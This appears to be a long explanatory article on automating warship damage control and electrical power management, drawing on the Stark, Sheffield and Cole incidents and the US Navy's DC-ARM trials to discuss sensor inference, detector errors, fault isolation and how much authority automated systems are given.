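# Automated damage control and power management on warships: what AI can safely decide alone and how operators verify it

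## What happens when a warship is hit, and who responds

Damage control is the work of containing fire, flooding and structural damage aboard a ship and keeping it able to fight or survive. On a warship it starts within seconds of a hit. The crew must find out which compartments the weapon has wrecked, close off broken pipes and cables, hold back fire and water, and restore power to the most important equipment. Power management is the electrical part of this work. It involves matching generators to demand, disconnecting faulty cables, and choosing what to switch off when the remaining generators cannot supply everything. For most of the twentieth century, sailors did nearly all of this by hand. Navies have since automated parts of it, with systems that range from a single valve that closes when pressure drops to software that runs pumps, valves and spray nozzles across the ship.

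### The parts of the ship that matter

Watertight bulkheads (vertical walls) and decks divide the hull into compartments, so that a hole floods only part of the ship. Several compartments make up a fire zone. *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* (Darwin, 1988) describes US Navy fire zones as three or four watertight subdivisions long, with boundary bulkheads that run from the keel up through the superstructure to slow the spread of fire and smoke along the ship. These bulkheads do not slow fire spreading upward from one deck to the next.

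Water for firefighting comes from the fire main, a network of pressurised seawater pipes. On frigates of USS Stark's class, five electric pumps, each able to deliver about 3,800 litres a minute, feed two long mains, one on each side of the ship and on different decks. Cross-connections join the two mains into a loop. The loop supplies the fire hoses, the sprinklers in the missile magazine, the foam systems, the cooling for the air conditioning and the emergency cooling for electronics. During normal steaming, the loop's valves are open and one pump supplies all of it. At battle stations, the crew close three remotely operated valves to split the loop in two, so that one break cannot drain both sides.

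The electrical system is laid out similarly. Generators feed switchboards, which feed main cables called buses. In older layouts, a long cable connects each piece of equipment to a single switchboard, so a hit amidships can cut power to undamaged equipment at the bow. Zonal distribution divides the ship into electrical zones, each able to draw power from more than one main bus, usually one to port and one to starboard. If the port bus fails, switches inside the zone can connect its vital equipment to the starboard bus.

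A platform management system connects these parts. It is the shipwide software and network the crew use to monitor and control machinery, power and damage control equipment. Stark had a precursor, a console from which an operator could shut every fire zone door at once but could only monitor the ventilation. A US Navy research programme, Damage Control Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM), had a much more capable experimental system in 2001. *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* (Williams, Farley and colleagues, 2003) describes a supervisory control system that ran the fire main and a network of water mist nozzles, collected fire alarms, video and door positions, and let operators enter spoken reports. Operators could also set it to prioritise either saving the ship or keeping it able to fight.

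### One attack, from impact to recovery

On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at Stark in the Persian Gulf. The first broke the port fire main as it came through the hull. Its warhead did not explode, but the missile split in two and scattered burning propellant through the crew's sleeping quarters. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later, about two and a half metres further forward, and detonated just inside the hull.

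Darwin, an engineer at the US Naval Sea Systems Command, reconstructed what followed. The propellant carried its own oxidiser and burned at an estimated 1,650 to 1,930 °C. Almost at once, the sleeping quarters reached flashover, the point at which everything combustible in a room ignites together. The blast had destroyed three remotely operated fire main valves. A hand-operated valve that could have isolated the broken cross-connection survived, but fire and smoke kept the crew from reaching it. They had to close off the main much further aft, which cut off firefighting water to the whole forward part of the ship, including the sprinklers over a full missile magazine that the fire was heating.

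Sailors cooled the magazine with a hose from a portable pump, and a passing commercial salvage tug sprayed the missile hatch with its water cannon. This water and the flow from the broken main made the ship list, by about 16 degrees according to Darwin and nearly 12 according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Heat passing through the deck set fire to an electronics room above, and later to the combat information centre, from which the crew fights the ship. The fires were out by the next evening. The attack had killed 37 of the crew, none of them during the firefighting. Only one close-range gun in the combat system still worked. Stark kept its engines and electrical power throughout, and after repairs in Bahrain it sailed home to Florida.

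### Pumps need power, and generators need water

The British destroyer HMS Sheffield lost power as well as water after an Exocet missile hit it on 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War. Dimmer and Woodfine, in *Fire-Fighting & Damage Control in Surface Warships*, report that the missile broke the fire main near the point of impact, while damage to the forward generators and the electrical supply stopped two of the fixed fire pumps. The crew tried to isolate the break and restart the other pumps, but they could not tell one isolating valve from another in the dense smoke. The fire main lost all its water, and the crew had to rely on portable pumps. Dimmer and Woodfine count this among the reasons the ship was eventually lost.

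The dependence also runs the other way. In October 2000 a boat bomb tore a hole in the destroyer USS Cole in Aden. According to the U.S. Navy, the blast ruptured a seawater pipe in the forward power conversion room, which distributes electricity to the front half of the ship, and a crew member recalled having no power forward. Days later the only working generator stopped. America Abroad Media's *Crewmembers efforts after the attack* reports that the pumps stopped too and water rushed in. The rising water crushed a bulkhead and flooded more compartments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water Rushes Into Cole After Power Failure*. When the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine in 1988, restoring power saved the ship. According to *The Captain of a Navy Frigate Saved His Sinking Ship*, sailors below deck used their last flask of compressed air to restart a diesel generator,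 which brought back the fire main and the pumps that clear floodwater.

A generator's engine gives up heat to seawater, usually through a heat exchanger, and it will trip or overheat if the flow stops. Closing a valve to stop a leak may therefore cut off a generator's cooling, and restoring power to a pump may send current into a flooded compartment. Live damaged cables can also start fires. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Cole (DDG-67)* credits the crew with preventing catastrophic fires by promptly isolating damaged electrical systems and containing leaking fuel. The person or program restoring the ship has to carry out the steps in the right order across both the water and electrical networks.

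Designers can make pumps less vulnerable to a loss of electrical power. After Sheffield, Dimmer and Woodfine proposed diesel-driven pumps that need no electricity, at least one pump in every smoke zone, and a second electrical supply for each electric pump with an automatic changeover switch. That switch is about the simplest automation possible here, because it has one job and needs no information about the rest of the ship.

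### The people who respond

The damage control officer (damage control assistant in some navies and in the earlier American reports) directs the response from a compartment called Damage Control Central. A console operator and a plotter assist, and the plotter updates the plot of the damage as reports come in. Repair parties muster at repair stations around the ship, which are stocked with hoses, breathing apparatus and tools. In each party, investigators look for damage, attack teams fight the fire with hoses, and others cool the surrounding bulkheads or carry equipment.

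According to *Results of 1998 DC-ARM/ISFE Demonstration Tests* (Williams, Tatem and colleagues, 2000), the official manning document for an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer assigns 110 of the crew to damage control. The number in place when a weapon hits depends on the ship's readiness. Stark had a third of its crew at battle stations, and the explosion killed several of its most experienced damage control sailors in their living quarters. Less experienced sailors took over, and Darwin thought they did remarkably well.

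### Why navies automate the work

Of the arguments for automation, speed is the one engineers can quantify. For the 2001 trials, Williams and colleagues used earlier fire experiments and damage models to predict a timeline of how fire might spread from a missile hit if nobody stopped it.

| Minutes after the hit | What could happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missile detonates in the communications centre and opens holes into the decks above and below |
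| 1–2 | The radio transmitter room next door ignites |
| 2–5 | The machinery room below reaches flashover |
| 5 | The communications centre and combat information centre reach flashover |
| 10 | Fire starts on the next deck up |
| 12–16 | Five more neighbouring compartments ignite |
| 21 | The last of the neighbours reaches flashover |

On Stark, the fire climbed far more slowly. Darwin estimated that it took one to two hours to pass through the deck above the sleeping quarters and about two more to reach the combat information centre. These estimates assume combustible material lay against the hot deck or bulkhead, so they describe a bad case rather than a typical one. The timing of the opening minutes is more certain. Darwin also puts flashover in a weapon fire at one or two minutes, and a repair party can hardly dress and reach the scene in that time. Electrical faults leave even less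 time, often a fraction of a second.

The other large reason is money, because a warship serves for decades and its crew is a large part of its cost. *DD21 Land Attack Destroyer* (de la Garza, 2001) examined a US plan for a destroyer with a crew of 95 instead of about 325. Its backers expected the smaller crew to save 40 to 60 per cent of the ship's lifetime cost, and the planners treated technology as a direct replacement for sailors. De la Garza, a naval officer, judged the cut feasible under certain conditions. But a smaller crew has fewer people to take over when the automation fails, so Williams and colleagues accepted that the new systems would have to be more reliable.

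Damage control also endangers the people who go in. On Stark, firefighters could get no closer than about 12 metres to the fire for many hours. Their own water flashed to steam and burned them, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute they could reach only one of the ship's three damage control lockers. If a valve closes automatically, nobody has to go in to close it. Stark is an imperfect example of this benefit, though, because the valves the blast destroyed were the remotely operated ones. Automatic equipment is exposed to the same damage as everything else in its compartment.

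### How far a system may go without a person

An authority level defines how much a system may do before a human agrees. At the lowest level, "recommend", the system proposes an action that a person must then carry out or order. At the middle level, "act unless vetoed", it announces an action, waits a set time, perhaps ten seconds, and proceeds if nobody objects. At the highest level, "act and report", it acts at once and tells the crew afterwards.

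The level applies to each action, not to the whole system. In 2001 the DC-ARM supervisory system worked at the "act and report" level when it closed valves around a broken fire main and sprayed water mist along fire boundaries without any input from the damage control officer. It only recommended sending people to fight a fire, or starting the fans that clear smoke from the passageways. Nothing in the published description matches the middle level. The officer could override the automatic actions by stopping, reversing or blocking them, but an override may come after the valve has moved, while a veto comes before. If the system is wrong about where the pipe broke, that difference could decide whether a hose team loses its water.

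A year earlier, the programme had kept the same equipment under closer human control. In the 2000 trials, operators ran the water mist, fire main and smoke control from a console, following the officer's spoken orders. The researchers called this remote manual operation.

### Three kinds of program under one name

Writers on naval automation use "artificial intelligence" loosely. De la Garza, for example, wrote of "near artificial intelligence" and explained it as "smart systems". The term covers three quite different kinds of program.

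Fixed logic is a set of rules an engineer wrote in advance. The DC-ARM water mist control is an example. When the sensor readings indicated a fire of medium size or larger, the controller turned on the nozzles in that compartment and kept them on until the temperature fell to 50 °C or someone at the scene asked for the water to stop. Below 50 °C it pulsed the spray, on half the time and off half the time. When it was cooling a neighbouring compartment as a boundary, it sprayed for about 30 per cent of each cycle once the air there reached 60 °C. Anyone can read such rules and work out what the controller will do with a given reading.

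Optimisation starts from a goal and a model of the ship, and searches for the best settings. Suppose each load *i* needs power *pᵢ* and has importance *wᵢ*, and the surviving generators can supply *P*. The program sets each *xᵢ* to 1 (on) or 0 (off) to make the sum of *wᵢxᵢ* as large as possible while keeping the sum of *pᵢxᵢ* at or below *P*. For illustration, suppose 1.5 megawatts remain, a radar needs 0.9 (importance 6), two fire pumps need 0.3 each (importance 5 each), and a chilled water plant needs 0.6 (importance 5). The best total is 16, with the radar and both pumps on and the chilled water plant off. If the radar overheats without chilled water, that plan is useless, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the model omits the dependence. Once the model includes it, the best plan is to run both pumps and the chilled water plant with the radar off, for a total of 15.

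A learned policy is a function that maps sensor readings to actions. Its settings come from training, typically on many simulated hits. Because nobody writes its rules or can read them afterwards the way one reads the water mist rules, confidence in it has to come mostly from tests. The 2001 trials used a learned component to help detect fires, but not to choose actions. Prototype fire detectors passed readings from several sensors to a probabilistic neural network, a classifier that compares new readings with stored examples, and the network returned a probability of fire. Fixed thresholds then triggered a warning at 0.75 and an alarm after three consecutive probabilities above 0.85.

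### The DC-ARM trials, 1998 to 2001

The Office of Naval Research funded the programme, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran its trials aboard the ex-USS Shadwell, a former landing ship that the US Navy keeps at Mobile, Alabama, for fire tests. The team rebuilt the forward part of the ship to resemble an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, with similar compartments, accesses and fire main. Serving sailors fought real fires there while researchers watched from a separate control room.

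In the baseline series of September 1998, thirty sailors used the technology then aboard new ships to handle fires and fire main breaks that grew more severe from test to test. A destroyer's full damage control organisation needs more people than that, so the researchers estimated its performance by analysis. They later acknowledged that the simulated missile damage was milder than the Naval Surface Warfare Center had predicted. For September 2000 they extended the wrecked area over three decks and introduced the new equipment under remote manual control. In September 2001 they put the fire main and water mist under automatic control and tested a smaller crew organisation, with only half of its members taking part. Some of the sailors in the 2001 tests came from USS Cole, which had been bombed less than a year earlier.

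The 2001 series had five peacetime tests and four wartime tests. The peacetime tests used small fires and harmless sources of smoke or fumes, such as a toaster and a diesel engine. Each wartime test simulated one hit by an anti-ship missile with a medium-sized warhead. The team removed panels in two decks to make the blast holes. In the primary damage area (the compartments that the weapon wrecks directly), they lit a 3.5-megawatt fuel spray and stacks of timber and jammed the doors shut. The neighbouring compartments held bins of wood and bunks with bedding that could catch fire. In three of the four wartime tests, the team also opened a break in the fire main within a minute or two of the hit.

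They also corrupted the sensor data. Sensors in the primary damage area returned –5000, the value the recording system gives for a cut wire. In some neighbouring compartments, readings had random errors of up to 50 per cent in either direction, or swung wildly to imitate a loose connection. The supervisory system received only the corrupted values, while the control room recorded the true ones.

The 1998 and 2001 series had different wartime goals, so their results are not directly comparable. The 1998 goals were fixed times, such as nine minutes to set a boundary above the fire and eight to isolate a broken fire main. In 2001, a broken main counted against the system only once somebody needed the water or the flooding became a problem. The other 2001 goals were conditions to maintain, such as no more than 80 °C in the neighbouring compartments and at least 6.1 metres of visibility in the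 passageways.

In their 2001 wartime tests, Williams and colleagues assumed that the hit was survivable, that propulsion and electrical power remained available afterwards, and that the computer network had already healed itself if the missile had damaged it. They also assumed that the water mist pipes had no unisolated breaks and that every member of the damage control team was alive. Some of these assumptions did not hold in real attacks. Sheffield lost generators, Cole lost its last working one, and Stark lost experienced damage control sailors in the first minute. Because power was guaranteed, the trials could test how automation handles fire and water, but not how it handles a fire pump that stops because its generator has stopped. The supervisory system also received warning of the missile and an estimate of the damage before impact, and the crew were at battle stations with the watertight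 doors closed. By contrast, Stark's fire main valves were all open when the first missile struck.

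## How the system works out what is damaged

No sensor measures damage directly. A thermocouple, two joined wires whose voltage changes with heat, measures the air temperature at one point in a compartment. A gauge in the fire main measures the pressure at one valve. A person or a program has to infer from many such readings that one compartment is burning, the next is only hot and a third has lost its cables. This is harder after a hit because the weapon has destroyed many of the sensors closest to the damage.

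### The signals, and a simple way to combine them

The DC-ARM supervisory system of 2001 drew on the signals below. The weak points are ones that Williams and colleagues observed or acknowledged.

| Signal | Source in the 2001 trials | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Thermocouples just below the ceiling and just above the deck | Electrical interference caused spikes |
| Smoke | An infrared beam one metre long, mostly in passageways | Laboratory instruments, probably too large for a ship |
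| Gas | Analysers for oxygen, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide | Covered only four compartments |
| Water pressure | Sensors in the fire main and its smart valves (valves that can detect a rupture and close on their own) | One badly adjusted sensor misled the controller |
| Door position | A variable resistor that showed open, closed or clamped shut | Rated only to 100 °C, so the team fitted none to doors of burning compartments |
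| Video | 34 cameras | Smoke hid the picture, and somebody had to watch |
| Spoken reports | Radio and sound-powered telephones | Messages went missing, or operators entered them wrongly |

*Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM) Intelligent Controller* (Stover, Barr and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier DC-ARM prototype, a controller for a single compartment. The controller smoothed three temperature readings and calculated how fast each was changing. It combined those six numbers with the smoke density, hydrocarbon vapour concentration and water level to calculate five confidences between 0 and 1, for fire, smoke, flooding, dangerous heat and a potentially explosive atmosphere. Once a confidence passed a threshold, the controller began planning a response.

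Engineers wrote the functions that produced these confidences, so the controller used fixed logic, although its answers were graded. A confidence of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of fire only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. Stover and his co-workers demonstrated the controller in a transparent model compartment with real smoke, heat and water. This showed that the idea worked in a laboratory, but the test did not include fires in adjacent compartments.

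### A fire detector trained on examples

An ionisation smoke detector responds best to the fine particles from flames, and a photoelectric one to the larger particles from smouldering material. A toaster can cause a false alarm in either type. The DC-ARM detector combined both types in one unit and added sensors for carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. Gottuk, Wright and colleagues tested fourteen of these units across twelve compartments of the Shadwell in early 2001 (*Prototype Early Warning Fire Detection System*, 2002).

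The program first subtracts the normal background from each sensor's reading and stores the latest 25 readings. For each sensor, it calculates a level from the last ten readings and a slope, meaning how quickly the reading is rising or falling, from all 25. It then rescales the resulting eight numbers using the averages and spreads in the training data, so that carbon dioxide, measured in thousands of parts per million, does not outweigh a smoke reading of a few per cent.

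A probabilistic neural network then compares the eight numbers with stored examples. The patent *Identification of fire signatures for shipboard multi-criteria fire detection systems* describes this as building a probability density function from the training data and a "kernel width". In the standard version, each example at distance *d* from the new reading contributes exp(−*d*²/(2*σ*²)), where *σ* is the kernel width. The contribution falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. If *F* is the average contribution of the fire examples and *N* is that of the harmless ones, the probability of fire is *F*/(*F* + *N*). For instance, if *F* is 0.30 and *N* is 0.05, the probability is 0.86.

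That formula assumes that fires and harmless events are equally likely beforehand, but harmless events are more common on a ship because people cook and weld every day. If they were twenty times as common as fires, the same readings would give a fire probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 20 × 0.05), or about 0.23, so the result depends on this assumption as well as on the sensors.

The training data came from 160 events in the laboratory and aboard ship. The fires included smouldering mattresses, burning fuel, overheated cables and burning toast, while the harmless events included welding, cigarette smoke, engine exhaust and normal toasting. The system gave a first warning at 0.75 and raised the alarm only after three consecutive values above 0.85, so one stray reading could not set it off.

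In the peacetime tests of September 2001, Williams's team compared the prototypes with commercial smoke detectors mounted beside them. The times are measured from the start of each fire or nuisance source.

| Source | Prototype alarm (min:s) | First commercial alarm (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Burning rubbish bin | 1:24 | 2:04 |
| Smouldering cable, passageway | 2:11 | 3:39 |
| Smouldering computer monitor | 3:50 | 4:39 |
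| Smouldering cable, missile equipment room | 37:06 | 27:32 |
| Smouldering bedding | 12:05 | None |
| Toasting pastries (harmless) | None | None |
| Diesel exhaust (harmless) | None | None |
| Grinding a painted steel bulkhead (harmless) | 0:53 | Alarmed later |
| Welding (harmless) | 1:22 | 1:04 |

The prototype detected all five real fires, four of them faster than the commercial detectors did, but it was more than nine minutes slower in the missile equipment room. It was no better at avoiding false alarms, since both kinds of detector ignored the toaster and the diesel but alarmed for grinding and welding. Gottuk and colleagues had concluded from the tests six months earlier that the system kept its immunity to nuisance sources. The training data included welding and grinding steel, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the false alarms, although paint fumes may have made the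 grinding look more like a fire. Four harmless sources are too few to establish a false alarm rate, and Williams and colleagues called for further tests.

Requiring three high readings delays the detector's alarm. The supervisory system displayed an alarm as soon as a single value passed 0.85. For the smouldering bedding, this happened at 9 minutes 27 seconds, more than two and a half minutes before the detector's own alarm, and responders were on the scene before the detector alarmed. For the welding, the supervisory alarm came three seconds before the detector's, and a team responded although there was no fire. The three-reading rule protects well against electrical noise, but less well against welding, which produces smoke for minutes, so one high reading tends to follow another.

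The US Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers, which are in service, carry smoke, heat and infrared flame detectors, including units that draw in air and test it for smoke. MSA Safety, a supplier, says these have a low false alarm rate, but this is a vendor's claim about detection in general, not after a missile hit.

### When silence counts as evidence

The wartime tests did not include the prototype detectors. In those tests, the supervisory system had to assess fires mainly from temperature, including in compartments where no sensors were working.

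The system sorted each sensor into one of three groups: working with normal readings, working with abnormal readings, or not working. It then looked for neighbouring compartments with abnormal or missing data and generally treated them as one primary damage area. It also had a prediction, made before impact, of what the missile would destroy. Where sensors were not working and damage had been predicted, the display showed a fully developed fire, although no instrument was measuring one.

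Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability, shows when this is reasonable. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a sensor goes silent with probability 0.9 if its compartment is burning and 0.5 if it is not, because blast also cuts cables to compartments that never catch fire. Suppose the prediction gives a compartment a 0.6 chance of burning. Then:

- the chance that it burns and the sensor is silent is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54;
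- the chance that it does not burn and the sensor is silent is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20;
- given silence, the chance of fire is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.20), or about 0.73.

For a compartment far from the predicted impact, where the prior chance of fire is 0.05, a silent sensor raises that chance to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.475), or about 0.09. In both cases, the silent sensor multiplies the odds of fire by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Most of the confidence in the first case came from the impact prediction, before the sensor failed.

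So a wrong prediction could do harm. In all four wartime tests the simulated missile struck the communications centre, and the published accounts describe no test in which it hit somewhere unexpected. Williams's team recommended comparing the system's performance with and without the prediction, which their trials had not done.

### Why sensors fail together

If six silent sensors all run through one cable, and a fragment has cut it, they count as a single piece of evidence. In the example, their silence should then multiply the odds of fire by 1.8 only once, which raises the compartment's chance of fire from 0.05 to about 0.09. Treating them as six separate pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1.8 six times and wrongly raise the chance to about 0.64.

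Sensor losses after a hit are correlated because one blast reaches all the sensors in a compartment, and sensors may also share a power supply, a cable route or a data cabinet. On the Shadwell, all fourteen prototype fire detectors sent their signals to a single data acquisition system in a room on the starboard side of the second deck. A hit there would have cut off detectors in twelve compartments, most of them undamaged. Thermocouples need no external power, but a hit can still cut their wires.

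A program with maps of both the wiring and the compartments can infer whether sensors have gone silent because of local damage or a failed cabinet. If the silent sensors are all in one place but use different cables, the likely cause is damage there. If they are scattered around the ship but all connect to one cabinet, the cabinet has probably failed. The 2001 trials avoided this problem because the network was assumed to have already healed itself.

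### What the wartime tests got right and wrong

In 1998, investigators took 18 minutes on average to establish the extent of the primary damage area. In the four tests in 2001, the supervisory system took 7, 5, 19 and 21 seconds, though the 5-second figure covers most of the area rather than all of it. The summary of the trials gives about four seconds for an initial assessment. The system had warning of the missile, and it marked all four wrecked compartments correctly in every test.

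The team had corrupted four of the six sensors in the auxiliary machinery room before a fire started there. The other two were enough for the system to report the fire 70 seconds after it started.

Outside the wrecked area the results were much less tidy. The test accounts contain at least twelve fires that did not exist.

| Cause | Compartments wrongly shown as burning | Minutes until someone found no fire |
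|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor data | Entrance to the missile equipment room, twice | About 7 and 20 |
| Real heat from a fire next door | Chief petty officers' quarters, three times; missile equipment room, once | About 3 to 12 |
| Spike in a thermocouple signal | A passageway; a maintenance room | About 5 and 2 |
| Mistaken or misread spoken report | Engineering storeroom; operations office; missile equipment room | About 12 and 2 for the first two |
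| Not stated | Combat system office | About 4 |

The quarters were directly above the crew's living space, one of the wrecked and burning compartments, and smoke came up through cracks in the deck. The thermocouples in the quarters correctly measured air at 68 °C or more, but the system wrongly inferred a fire from the heat. The water mist did no harm, since a compartment that hot needed cooling anyway, but in one test the false detection led the officer to post people at an extra boundary.

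Williams and colleagues blame electromagnetic interference for three false alarms in the thermocouples. In their accounts of the individual tests, they attribute two to brief spikes in the signal. The third may be when the display showed a fully developed fire in the combat system office, more than ten minutes after the water mist had put out a real one there. In the maintenance room, the system wrongly switched the water mist from boundary cooling to fire suppression before the officer saw on video that nothing was burning. Because a spike is much shorter than a fire, a simple rule requiring several high readings in a row, like the one in the smoke detectors, might have prevented this. The team recommended shielding, grounding and signal filtering.

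The system also missed fires. Because the prototype detectors were out of use, it relied on people to report small fires. In all four tests, someone at the scene or watching a camera was the first to notice fire in the combat system office. In one test, the air there passed 100 °C and the water mist never came on.

Williams and colleagues admit that the errors they added to readings in neighbouring compartments came from "best-guess judgments" that nobody had studied or validated. They did not know what a warhead does to a live sensor network. The two false fires at the entrance to the missile equipment room are therefore evidence about the invented damage as much as about the program. A real hit might damage the sensors less, or it might produce faults that the trials left out, such as a sensor frozen at a normal value, which the program would have classed as healthy. Nobody staged the interference,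 so it is probably a better guide to what would happen at sea.

### Errors that came from people

Spoken reports are the usual check on sensors, but they also led to errors in the first wartime test. Investigators said the door of the engineering storeroom was hot. An operator entered this as a fire, and the water mist later ran in a compartment that had not caught fire. The investigators also reported a fire in the operations office when there was none.

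The second test produced a false location for flooding. Investigators correctly reported that the escape trunk of the auxiliary machinery room was full of water. Within about a minute, the report had changed to flooding in the auxiliary machinery room itself, and an attack team set off for it. The water was spreading into the main machinery room next door. About five minutes passed before the officer asked for an update and learned the right location. Until then, the supervisory system had the wrong location, and no sensor reading contradicted it.

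A program could store a team's observation, such as a hot door or a flooded trunk, with the time and the team's name, and draw its conclusion separately. It could then compare the report of a hot door with the storeroom's actual temperature of 60 °C, which it can't do if the operator has recorded only "fire".

### Finding a broken pipe

Damage is easier to identify in pipes than in compartments because the system can compare the water entering a closed section with the water leaving it. The two flows should match, and a difference that no open hydrant explains suggests a break. The central controller of 2001 used this flow balance. The smart valves could also act on their own by estimating hydraulic resistance, which is low in a broken pipe because a lot of water flows through it at very little pressure.

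The published accounts give detection times of 17 and 19 seconds for two of the three tests with a broken fire main. The controller isolated the breaks in 57 seconds to 1 minute 38 seconds, whereas isolation by hand took more than 13 minutes in 1998. Its only error came when a break and a flood occurred together, and the badly adjusted pressure sensor caused it to shut off more of the main than necessary.

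Newer work replaces the hand-written balance with learned models. *RL-Ballast* (2026), a study of the pipes that move ballast water between a ship's tanks, reports that Ferreño-González and colleagues (2025) used machine learning on pressure readings from a shipboard saltwater firefighting system to detect and locate ruptures. An error rate measured on an intact ship would not apply to one that has just lost a third of its gauges, so models for warships need to be tested with gauges failing along with the pipe.

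Sensors on every length of pipe are impractical on many existing ships, so the program in *RL-Ballast* uses failed attempts to move water as evidence and ranks the places where a blockage might be. The 2001 trials show why this is useful. In the last wartime test, the team had secretly disabled the water mist in the chief petty officers' quarters. The valves sent back no signal, so the system kept ordering water while the temperature climbed to nearly 300 °C. The officer worked out for himself that the mist was not working. A program could infer the same thing when the temperature keeps rising after an order to spray.

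### Forecasting fire and flooding

A damage picture is more useful if it includes a forecast. Williams's team prepared a timeline for the trials using three rules of thumb from fire experiments. A compartment of ordinary combustibles may reach flashover within five minutes of ignition. Fire may then spread to the compartment above within another five minutes, or through a side bulkhead within nine. By these rules, if the radio transmitter room reaches flashover at 7 minutes, the storeroom beside it ignites at 16 and reaches flashover at 21.

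The tests did not follow the timetable, which had both the missile equipment room and the combat system office igniting after 14 minutes. The missile equipment room ignited after about three and a half minutes in two tests and did not ignite at all in the other two. The combat system office was on fire by about 5 minutes in one test and only after 20 in another. Two conditions may have affected these times: water mist was cooling the neighbouring compartments, and the team had aimed a fuel spray at one bulkhead to heat it. Both have parallels in a real fire. An officer can use rules like these to decide which compartment to cool first, but they are a poor basis for promising a hose team ten safe minutes.

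Flooding follows more regular physics. Water enters a hole of area *A* at a depth *h* below the surface at a rate of roughly 0.6 × *A* × √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A hole of 0.1 square metres three metres down lets in about 28 tonnes a minute, seven times what one of Stark's fire pumps could deliver. In a compartment with 100 square metres of floor, the water rises by almost 30 centimetres a minute. A program can use two water-level readings taken a minute apart to estimate the size of the hole, and then predict when the water will reach a switchboard.

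The ship's motion can make this calculation inaccurate. At the 16-degree list that Darwin gives for Stark, a level sensor five metres from the centreline is off by about 1.4 metres, so a compartment needs sensors on both sides or a correction for the list. The forecast is also valid only while the bulkheads stay intact, and on Cole one gave way.

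## Isolating electrical faults and shedding load in the first seconds

Flooding usually gives a crew minutes to react, but an electrical arc can wreck a switchboard in about a quarter of a second. Automatic equipment therefore handles the first electrical steps after a hit. Relays locate the faulty section and open the circuit breakers around it. Transfer switches move vital equipment from a dead supply to a live one. If the remaining generators cannot carry the load, the control system sheds load by disconnecting less important equipment. Batteries or other energy storage can cover the shortfall until another generator starts.

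Public sources give times for most of these steps. The US Naval Sea Systems Command's *Electric Power Load Analysis (EPLA) for Surface Ships* (2012) is a guide to estimating how much power a ship needs. *Adaptive Zonal Protection for Ring Microgrids* (Orji, Schantz and colleagues, 2015) describes the relays on US destroyers. L3Harris' *Static Automatic Bus Transfer* (2022) is a manufacturer's data sheet for a transfer switch.

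| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Relay reports a switchboard fault | After at least 2 milliseconds of abnormal average power | Orji and colleagues |
| Solid-state switch moves equipment to its other supply | Under a quarter of a cycle, or about 4 milliseconds at 60 Hz | L3Harris |
| Control system sheds load | Within about a third of a second | Worked example below |
| Conventional breakers finish rerouting power | 1 to 2 seconds | Naval Sea Systems Command |
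| Standby generator comes online | Up to several minutes | Naval Sea Systems Command |

### Finding the faulty section

Selective protection means opening only the breakers closest to a fault, so that the rest of the ship keeps its power. This is fairly easy when the network branches like a tree, because current flows outwards from the generators and engineers can set the breakers nearer the generators to wait slightly longer than those further away. In a ring, current reaches the fault from both sides and its direction depends on which generators are running, so no single order of delays suits every case.

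The Flight IIA version of the Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has several interlocking rings. Three generator switchboards connect to six others, three on each side of the ship. Eleven relays, called multi-function monitors, measure voltage and current 2,000 times a second and exchange their results over Ethernet.

Each relay first checks the voltage and flags a possible fault if it falls below 70 per cent of normal or rises above 130 per cent, or if the timing of the wave shifts by more than 15 degrees. It then compares the power flow with the average before the disturbance, and confirms a fault only if the change is at least as large as that average. The direction of the flow shows where the fault is. If power rushes into a switchboard from both sides, the fault is in the switchboard or in something it feeds. If power enters a connecting cable from both ends, the fault is in the cable. Relays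 also apply a balance test to cables that run along the ship, much like the one used on the fire main in the 2001 trials. More than 6,000 amperes going in and fewer than 600 coming out indicates a fault.

Clearing a fault takes longer than the 2 milliseconds in the table. That figure applies to averages, which the relay may calculate over eight to ten cycles (up to 0.17 seconds at 60 Hz), and the breaker then needs time to open.

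After a single major fault, the relays keep half of the network running: the port switchboards, the starboard switchboards, the forward ring or the after ring, depending on where the fault is. This disconnects more than is needed to isolate one bad cable, and Orji and colleagues point out that engineers could program the relays to isolate a smaller section. The relays also cannot distinguish a fault inside a main switchboard from one further down the line. If the breaker on a minor panel fails to open, the ship could lose a whole switchboard.

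Engineers set the first detection thresholds from live tests, but they chose the time delays from computer simulations of the ship. According to the simulation study, later hardware tests might show that different delays are needed.

### Faults that draw too little current

A relay must not trip on the surge when a large motor starts, so its thresholds must be fairly high. Some faults stay below them. For example, a damaged cable touching the hull through a poor contact may draw no more current than a pump but still start a fire.

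Arcs are the most dangerous of these faults. Land, Eddins and Klimek (2004) report in *Evolution of Arc Fault Protection Technology at APL* that major electrical fires occurred on US Navy ships more than six times a year. Kurek explains in a paper on the Navy's arc detectors that an arc can reach 6,000 °C and that most switchboard parts withstand this for only about 0.25 seconds. An ordinary breaker may take several seconds to open because the arc's current is low.

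The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Land worked, developed a separate detector to find and extinguish arcs. But NSRP, a US shipbuilding research programme, describes existing arc detectors as unreliable and prone to false alarms, and many of the older ones as obsolete. It plans laboratory tests of a replacement based on a commercial relay.

Orji and colleagues propose lowering the relays' thresholds whenever it is safe. Their program identifies which equipment is running from the pattern of power it draws. Once the largest motors have started, the relay no longer has to allow for their starting surge and can respond to weaker faults. The team demonstrated this on a bench model with two 5-kilowatt generators. On a damaged ship, the program might classify a stopped motor as running, and restarting that motor could then trip a healthy circuit.

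### Moving vital equipment to another supply

A warship can lose half its switchboards without losing half its vital equipment. In a zonal layout, an automatic bus transfer switch connects an important load to whichever of the zone's two buses is live. Different switchboards feed the two buses, so one failure should not take out both.

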